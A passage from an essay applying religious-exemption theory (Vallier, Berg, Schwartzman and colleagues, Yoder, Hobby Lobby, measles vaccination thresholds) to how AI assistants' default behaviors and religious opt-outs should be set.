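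The study classifies Llama's refusal as based on ethics and Haiku's as based on policy. Gaus's extension fits the Llama example better, because that refusal implied that the user ought not to want the tweet. Haiku's refusal mostly described what the assistant was for. A company can therefore avoid most of this objection by having its assistant decline without a lecture. Even a lecture is a weak demand, since the assistant will not shun the user or hold a grudge if he ignores it.

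Some people nevertheless treat a chatbot's answers as authoritative. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who rely on AI answers as a kind of logical authority when they criticize religious doctrines, while others object that a machine has no spiritual authority. A company whose users defer to its product has a strong reason to be careful about religion. But the users chose to defer without the company demanding it, so this influence is not grounds for an exemption.

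Another proposal is to widen the idea of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that some theorists include structural coercion, roughly, institutions constraining people by how they arrange their options, without anyone making a threat. If most banks, clinics and employers built their services on two or three companies' models, a default in those models could limit people who had never opened a chatbot. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that private companies already govern people through AI, and allows that consent to a company's terms has only some role in making such power legitimate. Consent would count for even less if a person's bank had accepted the terms and he had never seen them.

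A case in Cole's *When Does Balancing Justify Religious Exemptions?* suggests a more direct link between private rules and state coercion. Jonah, an Orthodox Jew, wants to join a police force that requires officers to work some Saturdays. Cole considers an exemption from this requirement a legal exemption because the law empowers the employer to set the rota. The law also lets OpenAI set its defaults, so one could argue that state power backs them too.

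That argument would make a restaurant's menu state coercion too, because the law lets the owner decide what to cook. To distinguish the police rota from the menu, we have to ask what each person loses by going elsewhere. Jonah loses the career he wanted, while a diner who dislikes the menu loses one meal, and most chatbot users are in the diner's position. Structural coercion therefore depends on the earlier test of whether people can leave without losing too much, though it applies that test to everyone the default affects, not only the company's customers.

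### Being made to act and being refused help

Vallier expects conflicts of conscience mainly when the state makes people act. The political theorist Bouke de Vries sets a similar condition in *Liberalism, (Religious) Diversity and Legal Exemptions*. He would grant an exemption when a legitimate law forces someone to violate a demand of her conception of the good, provided that the state can still achieve justice and security. An AI default rarely forces the user to violate such a demand, though users might still have three complaints about it.

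| Complaint | With an AI assistant | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| He has to take part in something | It signs him up for an interest-bearing loan | A Quaker drafted into the army |
| He sees something unwanted | It lists such a loan among his options | A Catholic whose bus carries an advertisement for contraception |
| It refuses to help him | It will not write his tract | A couple whose wedding a photographer will not photograph |

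Assistants that carry out tasks can make a user take part in something he objects to, which chatbots that only produced text could hardly do. Suppose the Muslim user tells an assistant to buy him a car within a monthly budget, and by default it arranges the cheapest loan in his name. He now owes interest, which his faith forbids. His objection would be as serious as the Quaker's, although, unlike the Quaker, he could have prevented the problem with one instruction. If the company did not let him give that instruction, and he had no other practical way to buy a car, Vallier's argument would fit his case well.

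Seeing a loan on a list is a much lighter burden, because he can ignore it. The adult Jehovah's Witness can likewise read a recommendation to accept blood and refuse. Some content is harder to dismiss. A Muslim who believes it is wrong to look at pictures of Muhammad has already done what he considers wrong once he sees one in an answer about art history, so showing it to him is close to making him take part.

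Advice can also affect believers without making them do anything. Kadous and colleagues ask whether it leaves a person closer to or further from living as her tradition teaches. In one of their test cases, a Catholic whose siblings favor assisted death must make medical decisions for their father, who is dying of cancer. Assisted death is legal where he lives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told the user was a practicing Catholic, explained that the Church could not approve. It described care that would relieve the father's pain and suggested calling a priest. One judge scored this answer +1.

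The user then asked the model to set the faith aside and say which choice was sensible. The model went through a secular checklist and concluded that, if certain conditions were met, the father's own decision should carry great weight. The judge scored the full conversation −1.

Under Vallier's argument, the user has no complaint about the second answer, because the user had asked for secular advice and the model did not make anyone consent to anything. Kadous and colleagues judge advice by the tradition's texts rather than the user's own version of the tradition, but a defeater has to be a reason the person actually has, at least after moderate idealization. A Catholic who fears her own weakness at such a moment could ask in advance for an assistant that will resist her. The study suggests that a one-page guide to her tradition would help with this more than a line naming her faith, because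 the line improved the models' first answers but did not keep their answers consistent under pressure.

Some religious critics object that assistants help too readily. In *JaleesBench* (2026), an earlier test of advice to Muslims, a user asks for a message cutting off a mother who constantly criticizes. Ansari, an assistant made for Muslims, refused to draft it and explained that a child may disobey harmful demands without ending the relationship. GPT-5.5 agreed to help, and its reply received the lowest score because Islam obliges people to maintain that relationship. An exemption could not answer this criticism, because the user wanted the message and the objection comes from other people who care how Muslims live.

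A refusal to help is a different case because the user needs the assistant to do something, not just to stop. The closest legal comparison may be a prisoner who asks for kosher food. In 2000, Congress passed a separate law applying the Religious Freedom Restoration Act's test to state prisons, and in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld an order that Florida offer kosher meals to prisoners with sincere religious reasons for keeping kosher. The prisoner has a strong claim to this service because the state has locked him up. He can't shop or cook for himself, so without the meal he must break his religious duty or go hungry. After his release, he would have no such claim to kosher food from every pizzeria.

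The prisoner also asks for the dinner that everyone around him receives, in a form he can accept. Similarly, the Muslim user who asks about finance wants the same help with buying a car that other users get, in a form he can use. He lacks the prisoner's other ground, since he can find that help elsewhere. If the Jehovah's Witness had to use his hospital's assistant and it would discuss only operations with transfusion, he would have both grounds, and his claim would be about as strong as the prisoner's.

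The condemnation request has neither feature. The user wants tracts that the assistant writes for nobody, and he can produce them without it. Even if his religion obliges him to denounce the group, it presumably does not oblige him to use ChatGPT. He loses only some convenience, whereas the claimant in *Sherbert* lost an income because she obeyed God. A man who could not write without AI because of a disability would have a better case, but only for an assistant that took his dictation, since he would not need one to compose the tracts for him.

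### The company's own liberty

The presumption against coercion places the burden of justification "on the interferer, not on the person interfered with," in the words of the philosopher Stanley Benn, whom the encyclopedia quotes. It is hard to see how OpenAI interferes with a user by declining his request for a tract. If a court ordered OpenAI to write the tract, however, the state would be interfering with OpenAI and would have to justify the order to the people who run the company.

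In the condemnation case, Vallier's argument favors the company. OpenAI is in the position of the Albuquerque wedding photographers, with the user as the couple they turned away. The same presumption would protect the makers of Chowon, the Korean service for Christians, if an atheist demanded that it produce arguments against God. A believer who wants religious services to be free to refuse such requests has a reason to give secular companies similar freedom.

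This point holds even if Vallier is right to doubt that publicly held companies have a conscience, because the presumption protects people's ordinary choices as well as their deepest convictions. Conscience matters when someone needs a defeater, a reason to reject a state justification that nearly everyone else accepts. A small religious company could then object to writing something it considers sinful, while a large public company might have only commercial reasons.

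American law protects some of this freedom as freedom of speech. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites would have expressed a message she rejected. A chatbot's answers are less certain to count as anyone's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech. Vallier's presumption does not depend on how courts resolve this, because it protects liberty in general.

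A user might reply that he is making a moral claim on the company and does not want a court to enforce it. He would then avoid coercing OpenAI, but he could no longer use the part of Vallier's argument that concerns coercion. If he relies instead on Gaus's extension to moral demands, that extension also applies to his own demand. He would have to show that OpenAI's staff have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept a rule that they must help him. They may well have such a reason in the finance case, where leaving out loans is almost no burden to them. They are unlikely to have one for helping to attack a religious group.

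The company's claim to liberty is weaker when people depend on its product. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes platforms that moderate speech as private institutions whose power the public experiences as "quasi-public". This fits an assistant that controls access to a bank or hospital better than one that helps people with essays. In the hospital example, if the hospital gave the Jehovah's Witness a human adviser instead, the AI company could remain free to decide what its model writes. His claim would then be against the hospital, which made the assistant unavoidable.

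A company can also have reasons to respect its users' values that don't depend on Vallier's argument. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that developers could avoid imposing their values on the world by relying on human rights, if people of many cultures support them. Human rights would help explain why an assistant should not attack religious minorities. They help the finance user less, because a company could respect everyone's human rights and still recommend a loan with interest.

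### When the law decides what a chatbot says

Vallier's argument applies more directly when the state uses AI or tells companies how their AI must behave. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) discuss systems that governments use to allocate benefits, process immigration claims and assess criminal risk. They call these uses acts of governance, and argue that individuals have a constitutional right to resist systems that impose an orthodoxy or intrude on conscience, or that credibly threaten to. They draw on early Protestant political thought and reject the liberal approach to regulating AI, but Vallier could reach a similar conclusion from his own premises. If South Carolina required every applicant for unemployment benefits to use an AI assistant that rejected anyone unavailable on Saturdays, the case would be essentially the same as *Sherbert*.

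States have also begun to require certain behavior from private chatbots. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers companion chatbots, roughly those that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is an AI. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, which includes referring them to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours during a long conversation that the companion is not human.

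Two of the earlier doubts about Vallier's argument do not apply to these laws. The laws are coercive, because the state can penalize a company that disobeys. Users also cannot avoid the rules by switching companies, since every covered service in the state has to follow them. And unlike OpenAI, the state has no liberty of its own to set against the objector's.

It remains doubtful that the law requires users to do anything. Some merely find the reminders tiresome, and a user whose faith rejects psychiatry can read a crisis line's number without calling it. The law does require operators to act. Suppose a church runs a companion chatbot for lonely members and believes that anyone in despair should go to a pastor, never to a secular counselor. The law would require the church to refer people to a service it considers spiritually dangerous, so its complaint would resemble the Little Sisters'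 objection to signing the form.

To apply Vallier's test, we would ask whether the church has sufficient reason to prefer this law to no law. It might well prefer the law, because it can also tell the user to call a pastor, and the law protects its members when they use other chatbots. If it sincerely believes that making the referral is a grave sin, it may have a defeater. The danger to a suicidal user would then be the main argument against exempting the church. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI is easier to justify, since few religions require anyone to pass off a machine as a person.

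Under *Smith*, the church would probably lose a First Amendment claim based on religion, because California's law is not aimed at believers. The church could argue, as the Catholic preschools do in Colorado, that a rule with exceptions is not generally applicable, since the law leaves out customer-service bots and some video game characters. It could also argue that the state is compelling it to speak. In 2018 the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centers opposed to abortion, which California had ordered to tell clients about free or low-cost services that included abortion. But states have more room to require plain factual notices. A statement that a chatbot is an AI is such a notice, and a suicide hotline is much less controversial than abortion.

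Who makes the rule matters a great deal, as imaginary laws on the finance, medical and condemnation requests show. Suppose a state ordered every assistant that discusses car finance to recommend the cheapest loan. The Muslim user could still ignore the recommendation, but the state would be keeping him from advice that a willing company would otherwise give him. An Islamic bank with its own assistant would have a stronger objection, because it would have to recommend what it considers sinful. A law that made assistants recommend transfusions would affect believers similarly. The adult patient could still refuse the blood, but Jehovah's Witnesses who ran an assistant would have to use it to urge their own members to break a commandment.

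If a state banned assistants from writing tracts against religious groups, the user who asked for the condemnation would then have a coercive law to object to. The ban would apply to companies willing to help him. The state would have to justify it, and would no doubt appeal to the safety and standing of the people he wants to denounce.

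## When does harm to other people rule out an exemption?

Harm to others is probably the most familiar reason for refusing an exemption. A state would give the same reason for banning tracts against religious groups. But nearly every exemption burdens someone, so few would be granted if any burden were enough to refuse one. Vallier's ranking test cannot determine how large a burden is enough, because it does not measure how much each person loses.

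### Costs that fall on particular people

Schwartzman, Tebbe and Schragger argue in *The Costs of Conscience* (2018) that a government may not impose undue hardship on identifiable third parties when it accommodates believers. They compare three taxes. A tax on everyone to fund a church's core mission would amount to establishing a religion. A tax on everyone to buy kosher meals for Jewish prisoners is acceptable, because the whole public pays to protect religious freedom. A tax on the nonreligious prisoners alone to buy those meals would be wrong, even if it raised the same sum.

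The nonreligious prisoners could complain that the state was making them pay for someone else's religious observance and treating them as less than equal to the believers. James Madison made both complaints about a bill to fund churches in Virginia, and thought that even a contribution of "three pence" was too much.

The Supreme Court applied a similar limit in *Estate of Thornton v. Caldor* (1985). Connecticut had given employees an absolute right not to work on their Sabbath, however much this burdened their employers or coworkers. The Court struck down the law under the Establishment Clause, the part of the First Amendment that forbids laws "respecting an establishment of religion". In *Sherbert*, by contrast, the public paid for the claimant's benefits.

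Some long-standing exemptions burden particular people. The Supreme Court has unanimously upheld a church's right to dismiss a minister for reasons that would be illegal in another workplace. Schwartzman and colleagues treat such cases as a narrow exception that lets religious bodies choose their members and leaders.

Schwartzman and colleagues find exemptions from military service harder to explain, because someone else may have to fight in a pacifist's place. Defenders of the draft exemption answer that one objector barely changes anyone else's chance of being called up. But during the Vietnam War, objectors came to outnumber the men inducted. Schwartzman and colleagues accept that conscripts could fairly complain about an exemption on that scale. They apply the same limit to secular objectors, because the harm to the man sent instead is the same whether the objector was religious or not.

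### How much harm is too much?

The word "undue" leaves open how much hardship is too much. Lund (2016), in *Religious Exemptions, Third-Party Harms, and the Establishment Clause*, suggests four factors. One is how badly the exemption affects third parties. He mentions a man who sued over a noise ordinance that exempted church bells, saying the bells had wrecked his marriage.

Courts also consider how likely the harm is. Arkansas would not let a Muslim prisoner grow a half-inch beard, saying it threatened security. The threatened harm was serious, but the Supreme Court thought it too unlikely and ruled for the prisoner. In custody disputes between a Jehovah's Witness and a former spouse of another faith, the former spouse often argues that the child might one day need blood and that the Witness would refuse it. Courts have rejected this argument when the child is healthy, although parents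 have no legal right to deny a child a necessary transfusion.

The strength of the religious interest also matters. When a church dismisses an employee, she loses her salary and her whole insurance plan, which is worse than losing only contraception coverage. Lund reasons that if courts accept the larger loss, it must be because a church's interest in controlling its own staff is stronger than a company's interest in refusing to cover part of a health plan.

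Lund's remaining factor is whether the law already makes exceptions for secular reasons. The contraception mandate made many. Firms with fewer than 50 employees, which employed 34 million people, did not have to offer insurance. More than a third of the 149 million people with insurance through an employer had older plans, which the mandate did not yet cover. A government that accepts such exceptions for convenience has less reason to object to a small religious one. Employees affected by the religious exemption could still reply that the other exceptions don't help them.

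The law professor Thomas Berg argues in a 2016 article for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization, that harm should count against an exemption but not automatically rule it out. When the First Amendment was written, the law mostly recognized direct harms such as assault and theft. A modern state can declare many more things harmful, including an employer's refusal to let its workers unionize. Berg warns that if religious freedom ended wherever the law recognized a harm, the government could shrink that freedom just by creating new entitlements.

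Berg would therefore weigh how direct and severe the harm is against how close the practice is to the core of religious life. He considers a harm less serious if people knew about the objector's policy beforehand or can easily get the service elsewhere. He would exempt a small wedding photographer in a city with many others, but not a large business or one with market power in a thinly populated area. He and other scholars once proposed exempting businesses with up to five employees, unless the exemption would cause substantial hardship to a couple.

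Berg would strike down an exemption under the Establishment Clause only if its burdens on others were clearly disproportionate to the burdens it lifted from believers. Schwartzman and colleagues would normally strike one down if it caused significant hardship to an identifiable person. All of them would allow the kosher meals and the beard. They disagree most about employees, partly because they disagree about what the employees already had that an exemption could take away.

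### Hobby Lobby and the baseline

The contraception mandate entitled the women who worked for Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft stores, to insurance that paid the full cost of contraception. An exemption for the owners would take that coverage away. The women would suffer a harm compared with the law as the government wrote it, but would only miss a new benefit compared with the situation before the Affordable Care Act.

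Those who prefer the earlier baseline argue that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) limited the mandate from the start. If the government could never lawfully apply the mandate to the owners, their employees were never entitled to coverage from them. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the majority opinion, was sympathetic to this argument. He warned that the government could otherwise describe any regulation as a benefit to third parties, "rendering RFRA meaningless".

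The Court did not have to choose a baseline, because insurers could provide the coverage without the owners' involvement. Alito wrote that the effect on the women would be "precisely zero". Schwartzman and colleagues say this turned out to be wrong, because thousands of employees of Hobby Lobby and other companies went without the coverage until the government wrote new regulations.

Schwartzman and colleagues reject the earlier baseline, citing *United States v. Lee* (1982), in which an Amish employer refused to pay Social Security taxes for his workers. Workers had no right to a federal pension before Social Security existed, so on that baseline an exemption would not have harmed them. The Supreme Court refused the exemption anyway, because it would "impose the employer's religious faith on the employees". Schwartzman and colleagues add that only someone deeply committed to libertarian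 theory could think that a worker denied Social Security has not been harmed.

Berg agrees that the earlier baseline assumes what it is supposed to prove, but he says the other side's argument does too. A legislature that creates a right to contraception coverage might also decide that the right stops where it conflicts with an employer's conscience. It is unclear why only the first decision should set the baseline.

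A woman whose employer has an exemption is plainly worse off than a woman with the same job at another company. Whether anyone has wronged her is a separate question, though the two are easily confused. Berg's argument bears only on whether she had a claim to be treated equally. Even if a legislature may limit that claim, it should count her loss when deciding whether to do so.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

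Vallier and Garrett disagreed about both questions in their Cato Unbound exchange. Garrett listed what women lose if they cannot afford contraception, including the ability to space their pregnancies and a lower risk of some cancers. Vallier denied that his view would leave millions of women without coverage, because the government could provide contraception in other ways. That answer works only if the government does provide it. Employees lost coverage after *Hobby Lobby*, which suggests that the government should arrange the replacement before it grants the exemption.

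They also disagreed about businesses that turn away same-sex couples. Vallier argued that churches do not violate a couple's rights by refusing to recognize their marriage, and he extended the argument to closely held businesses. He wrote that a baker who refuses to make a wedding cake has a conscientious objection to the couple's union and is not calling them inferior.

Garrett replied that anyone who objects to same-sex marriage must consider it inferior to the marriages they recognize. She argued that a religious motive does not remove the insult, and that the couple also lose whatever they were refused. Vallier's reasoning would allow a coffee shop to turn away an interracial couple because its owners believed that God did not want the races to mix. This is a serious objection, since those owners could also say they objected only to the union. Vallier could answer that nobody reasonable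 holds such a belief, but then he would be judging the belief's content and would have to explain why the baker's belief is reasonable.

His more basic reply was that Garrett could not simply assume that couples have a right to be served, because a liberal theory must first specify which rights people have and what counts as harming them. He thinks religious reasoning has a large part in settling these questions, and that refusing someone a cake therefore doesn't violate their rights.

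Vallier has a point that whether a baker's refusal demeans a couple depends partly on what the refusal means, and people of different faiths may understand it differently. But the couple's reasons for feeling demeaned are as intelligible as the baker's reasons for refusing. If neither side can justify its view of harm to the other, the presumption against coercion favors the baker, because the state must justify any law that would force him to bake. A secular baker with an equally strong objection would win for the same reason.

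Letting one person's religion define harm to somebody else is riskier. A Jehovah's Witness could say that a transfusion injures his child because it breaks God's law. The user who wants tracts could say that denouncing people helps them because it may save their souls. If these beliefs settled what counts as harm, third parties would have no protection from anyone convinced he was helping them.

Vallier's own principle suggests that a person's religion can help determine what harms him but should not by itself determine what harms other people. The child and the people in the tracts are also members of the public, so the state owes them a justification by their own standards.

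Vallier concedes that couples might suffer if every baker in a region refused them, but he relies on the small number of people who ask for exemptions. A low national figure does not help a couple in a town with one bakery, where a single refusal leaves them with no local baker. Berg's condition about market power handles this case better because it depends on whether the couple can get a cake nearby.

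The concession also implies that officials can't always judge exemptions one at a time. Each baker in such a region does only what a lone objector does elsewhere, which Vallier thinks harms nobody, but together the bakers do harm. The same thing happens with vaccination, where one can roughly calculate when the harm begins.

### Measles and harms that add up

Suppose that a person with measles would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. An outbreak dies out if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, so no more than 1 in 15 people can be susceptible. The other 14 in 15, or 93.3 percent, have to be immune. Because the vaccine is 97 percent effective, slightly more people than that must be vaccinated:

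(1 − 1/15) / 0.97 ≈ 0.962.

About 96 percent of people therefore need the vaccine, though that percentage depends on how contagious measles is assumed to be. If each case causes 18 infections, the upper figure in Michigan Public (2026), the threshold would be about 97 percent. Health officials generally aim for 95 percent.

With a threshold of 96.2 percent, about 3.8 percent of a community can go unvaccinated, and that margin has to include people who can't have the vaccine for medical reasons. The US CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, updated in August 2026, reports that 4.2 percent of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine in the 2025–2026 school year, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier. Exemptions alone could therefore use up the whole margin.

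Medical exemptions have not risen since 2019–2020, so they do not explain the increase, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). Exemptions explain only part of the shortfall. Only 92.4 percent of kindergartners had completed their measles vaccination. If every exempt child had also completed it, coverage would have been at most 96.6 percent, just above the threshold. At least 3.4 percent of kindergartners had neither completed the vaccination nor received an exemption.

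Local vaccination rates matter more than the national average, because children mostly infect the people around them. Coverage among kindergartners ranges from 75.2 percent in Idaho to 98.9 percent in West Virginia, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026). In Spartanburg County, South Carolina, nearly 1,000 people had caught measles by March 2026. Almost 10 percent of students there had a religious exemption, up from 3.4 percent in 2020. One charter school in the county had a vaccination rate of 21 percent, according to Michigan Public's *In South Carolina, measles shows how far apart neighbors can be on vaccines* (2026).

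The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how many people each case would infect in these places.

| Place | Children vaccinated | New infections per case |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 98.9% | 0.6 |
| United States | 92.4% | 1.6 |
| Spartanburg County | about 89% | 2.1 |
| Idaho | 75.2% | 4.1 |
| The charter school | 21% | 11.9 |

These figures assume that the vaccination rate among schoolchildren applies to everyone the children meet, and they ignore immunity from past infection, so they are not forecasts. But they show how the same exemption can be nearly harmless in West Virginia and dangerous in the charter school. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO 2025) accordingly calls for 95 percent coverage in every community. In November 2026, after more than 5,400 cases that year, it decided that the United States had lost its measles elimination status (CBS News, *The U.S. has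 lost measles elimination status*).

A test limited to identifiable victims can miss this kind of harm. When a parent in Spartanburg signs a vaccine exemption form, nobody can say whom her child will infect, or whether he will infect anyone. But the risk falls far more heavily on children with weakened immune systems than on other people, whereas the cost of kosher meals is spread evenly. Kate Morrow, who lives in the county, had twins born very premature with weakened immune systems, and she told Michigan Public that her family had counted on the community to keep them safe. To take account of children like hers, a state has to consider the combined effect of all the exemptions in a place.

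New York ended religious exemptions from its school vaccination rules in 2019, after a measles outbreak. Three Amish schools sued and lost. The Supreme Court ordered the appeals court to reconsider in light of a 2025 decision favoring religious parents in a dispute over school storybooks. In June 2026, the Second Circuit upheld New York's law again in *Miller v. McDonald*. The judges found the law neutral toward religion and accepted the state's interest in stopping contagious disease, according to Anabaptist World's *Court again decides against Amish vaccine exemptions after Supreme Court ruling*.

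Even an exemption that endangers nobody can be unfair. In a state with very high vaccination coverage, an unvaccinated child benefits from other people's immunity without adding to it. *Liberty, Fairness, and the "Contribution Model" for Nonmedical Vaccine Exemption Policies* proposes that objectors should contribute to public health in another way, such as paying a tax for medical research or helping to prepare healthy school meals. Pacifists have traditionally done alternative service for the same reason. Such contributions address the unfairness well, but they don't prevent infection and would not have protected Morrow's twins.

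### How an assistant's answers affect other people

Some of an assistant's answers reach only the user, as when the Muslim user asks for advice without loans, but his wife may share the cost of following that advice. One solution is to require the other person's agreement. After *Lee*, Congress exempted Amish employers from Social Security taxes, but only for employees who share the objection and also apply for the exemption. Similarly, an assistant managing a couple's joint account could leave out loans once both spouses agreed.

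Other output, such as the tracts, is aimed at people outside the conversation. Suppose a landlord whose religion forbids him to rent to unmarried couples asks an assistant to write his rejection letters. Berg would let a small landlord turn such couples away if they could easily find another home. But if landlords all over a city used the same assistant to screen tenants and chose the same opt-out, an unmarried couple might find nowhere to live, even if each landlord owned only two apartments.

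An opt-out can also be harmless when one user has it but harmful when many do. Suppose an assistant recommends measles vaccination by default, and a company lets parents with religious objections turn the recommendation off. In a county where 97 percent of children are vaccinated, each case would infect about 0.9 others on average, so an outbreak would die out. If 5 percent of parents turn the recommendation off, and a fifth of them skip a vaccine they would otherwise have accepted, coverage falls to 96 percent. Each case then infects slightly more than one other person on average, and an outbreak can grow.

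The real effect might be much smaller, because parents who choose such an opt-out have probably already decided against the vaccine, and the assistant is only one of many influences on them. The effect depends on how many parents would have vaccinated their children if the recommendation had stayed on. A company could estimate that number with a survey or a trial, but not from a single conversation.

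The Religious Freedom Restoration Act is a poor guide to harms that add up across many exemptions. Under the Act, courts ask whether the government needs to apply a rule "to the person" who objects, and the answer will often be no, because one more unvaccinated child rarely changes anything. A judge who grants one exemption can wait to see how many other people ask for one. A company that adds an opt-out to its software may offer it to millions of people on the same day, so it should estimate the combined effect first.

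If the estimate was worrying, the company could limit the number of opt-outs in each county, but it would have to record users' religious choices by location and turn away parents who asked too late. A milder remedy would have the assistant stop urging vaccination but still answer questions about it accurately, and mention once that an unvaccinated child can infect others. This would respect the parents' decision without hiding its effect on other people's children.

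### The condemnation and medical requests

The user who wants tracts can point out that American law already tolerates much harmful speech, since the First Amendment protects hateful messages even when they make their targets less safe. Defenders of exemptions sometimes argue that religious freedom should be protected even when it causes similar harm. Schwartzman and colleagues reply that freedom of conscience differs from other rights because the people harmed can appeal to it too. This applies especially to a tract that attacks people for their religion.

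Freedom of speech lets the user publish a tract, but it does not oblige a company to write one for him. An exemption would increase the harm if the assistant wrote more tracts, or more persuasive ones, than he could produce himself. Denouncing sin may be close to the core of his religion, which counts in his favor on Berg's view, but he can still preach if the assistant refuses. The harm could range from an insult to an attack, depending on what he wrote and where he sent it, and the assistant could not check. Because the refusal burdens him so little, even a modest risk to the group is enough to rule out the exemption.

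OpenAI already lets any user translate or edit sensitive text that they supply. Under Lund's last factor, this exception weakens the case for refusing the man, but only slightly, because that text already exists, whereas the exemption he wants would create new attacks.

The adult Jehovah's Witness has a much better claim. The answer he wants is for his own use, and the danger is mainly to his own life. If he has children, they could lose their father, a greater harm than most of those in the court cases. But the law generally lets a competent adult refuse treatment even if other people depend on him. Leaving out a recommendation he already knows about probably adds little to the risk. His family's interest is a reason for the assistant to answer fully if he asks about the danger, but not to keep repeating advice he has rejected.

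His request about his child differs on almost every factor. The possible harm is the death of an identifiable person, and it is more likely than the harm in most of the custody disputes because this child is about to have surgery. The baseline is also clear, because the child's claim to necessary medical care existed long before any company chose a default. The father therefore cannot say that his child would lose only a new benefit.

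Harm therefore rules out leaving transfusion out of the answer, but the assistant can still explain the alternatives. Refusing to discuss them might make things worse. Schwartzman and colleagues argue similarly that without the rule that keeps confessions to a priest out of court, people might never confess, and nobody would gain the information. A father who expects a lecture may not ask the assistant anything, and would then miss its warning about refusing a transfusion.

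### Who speaks for people outside the conversation?

In *Caldor*, the employer burdened by the Sabbath law could challenge it in court. In *Hobby Lobby*, the federal government argued on behalf of the women who stood to lose contraceptive coverage. But in 2017 the Trump administration issued rules that exempted employers with religious or moral objections to the contraceptive mandate and did not require anyone to replace the lost coverage. Schwartzman and his two coauthors, who described these rules on the blog Take Care (2018), think third parties should be able to object for themselves, even when the government does not want to defend them.

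People affected by an assistant's output seldom have a chance to object. A couple who receive a landlord's letter may not know that an assistant wrote it, and a young child cannot complain about advice given to his father. OpenAI tells its assistant to consider third parties, but the assistant usually has only the user's account. The company also has a commercial reason to favor the user, who may be paying for the service, over a third party who may not be a customer.

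A company could make up for some of this by consulting the people affected before it offers an opt-out. It could ask pediatricians about the child's surgery, and members of religious minorities about the tracts. These advisers would be judging the general rule, so they would not need to see private conversations. They would have little real influence unless they could delay an opt-out or publish their objections. The company should also give outsiders a way to report harmful output, although this would help only people who suspected that it came from the company's AI.

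When harm builds up across many exemptions, someone has to count them. Health officials can spot the danger in a county like Spartanburg because schools record who is vaccinated. Nobody outside an AI company knows how many parents in a county have told their assistant to stop recommending vaccines. If the company published totals by region, officials could compare them with vaccination rates, but the company would have to leave out places where so few people had opted out that neighbors could guess who they were.

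## May a religious community set AI behavior for its members?

An opt-out can also affect members of the community who didn't ask for it. When the Muslim user tells an assistant to leave out loans, he changes the answers he gets and can change them back. In the school request, the leaders ask for the change, but the pupils get the altered answers. A pupil who wants to read about evolution can't switch the tutor back, because OpenAI ranks operators above users.

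The school therefore wants both to be exempt from the company's default and to set its own rule for its pupils. Even if the company should grant the exemption, it doesn't follow that the school may decide for each pupil. American courts have faced a similar problem when parents object to what a school would teach their children.

### The Amish and high school

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they turned 16. Three fathers in Green County, two of them Old Order Amish and one a Conservative Amish Mennonite, kept their children at home after eighth grade. They believed that high school, with its competition and worldly ambitions, would endanger their children's salvation and their own. Their lawyer proposed Pennsylvania's compromise, under which Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week, but the state superintendent rejected it. A county court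 convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Amish parents, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that only interests "of the highest order" could outweigh their claim. Wisconsin wanted schooling to produce self-sufficient citizens, but the Amish had supported themselves in America for more than 200 years and were training their teenagers to farm and keep house. The state also warned that children who later left the Amish would be ill-equipped to live outside the community. Burger called this speculative because the record contained no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members or that those who left became burdens on society.

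Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. He argued that exempting the parents would impose their idea of religious duty on the children, and that a court should first hear from any child mature enough to disagree. Frieda Yoder, who was 15, had testified that her own beliefs led her to stop going to school, so Douglas agreed with the ruling in her father's case. Nobody had asked Vernon Yutzy, 14, or Barbara Miller, 15, for their views, and Douglas wanted a court to do so. He did not think it would be hard to ask every school-age Amish child in Wisconsin, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256.

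Burger replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed they were keeping their children out of school against the children's wishes. He left open what a court should do if a child did want to attend. He described the state's case fairly, but the exemption shaped Vernon's and Barbara's lives whether or not they were parties to the case. Burger was also too quick to dismiss the children who leave. Douglas cited a book by John Hostetler, the parents' own expert witness, who had found that 30 percent of one Pennsylvania church had left.

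Justice Byron White joined the majority but thought the question was close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that a state may prepare them for a life other than their parents'. He would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had refused all schooling.

### Storybooks in Maryland

In the 2022–2023 school year, the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary English lessons. In one, *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl worries that her favorite uncle will have less time for her once he marries his boyfriend. The board at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, but it ended the practice within a year, saying that the growing number of requests disrupted classes. It also feared that children with gay parents would feel stigmatized when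 classmates left the room. Muslim and Christian parents sued.

The parents won 6–3 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Justice Alito wrote that a public school burdens parents' religious exercise when its teaching poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. He thought these books celebrated same-sex marriage to children too young to question a teacher. The board had also advised teachers to answer "That comment is hurtful" if a child said that someone born a girl can't be a boy. The Court held that courts must apply strict scrutiny to this kind of burden even if the rule is neutral and general, so the board could not rely on *Smith*. Until the lawsuit ended, the board had to tell the parents in advance when it would use such books and excuse their children.

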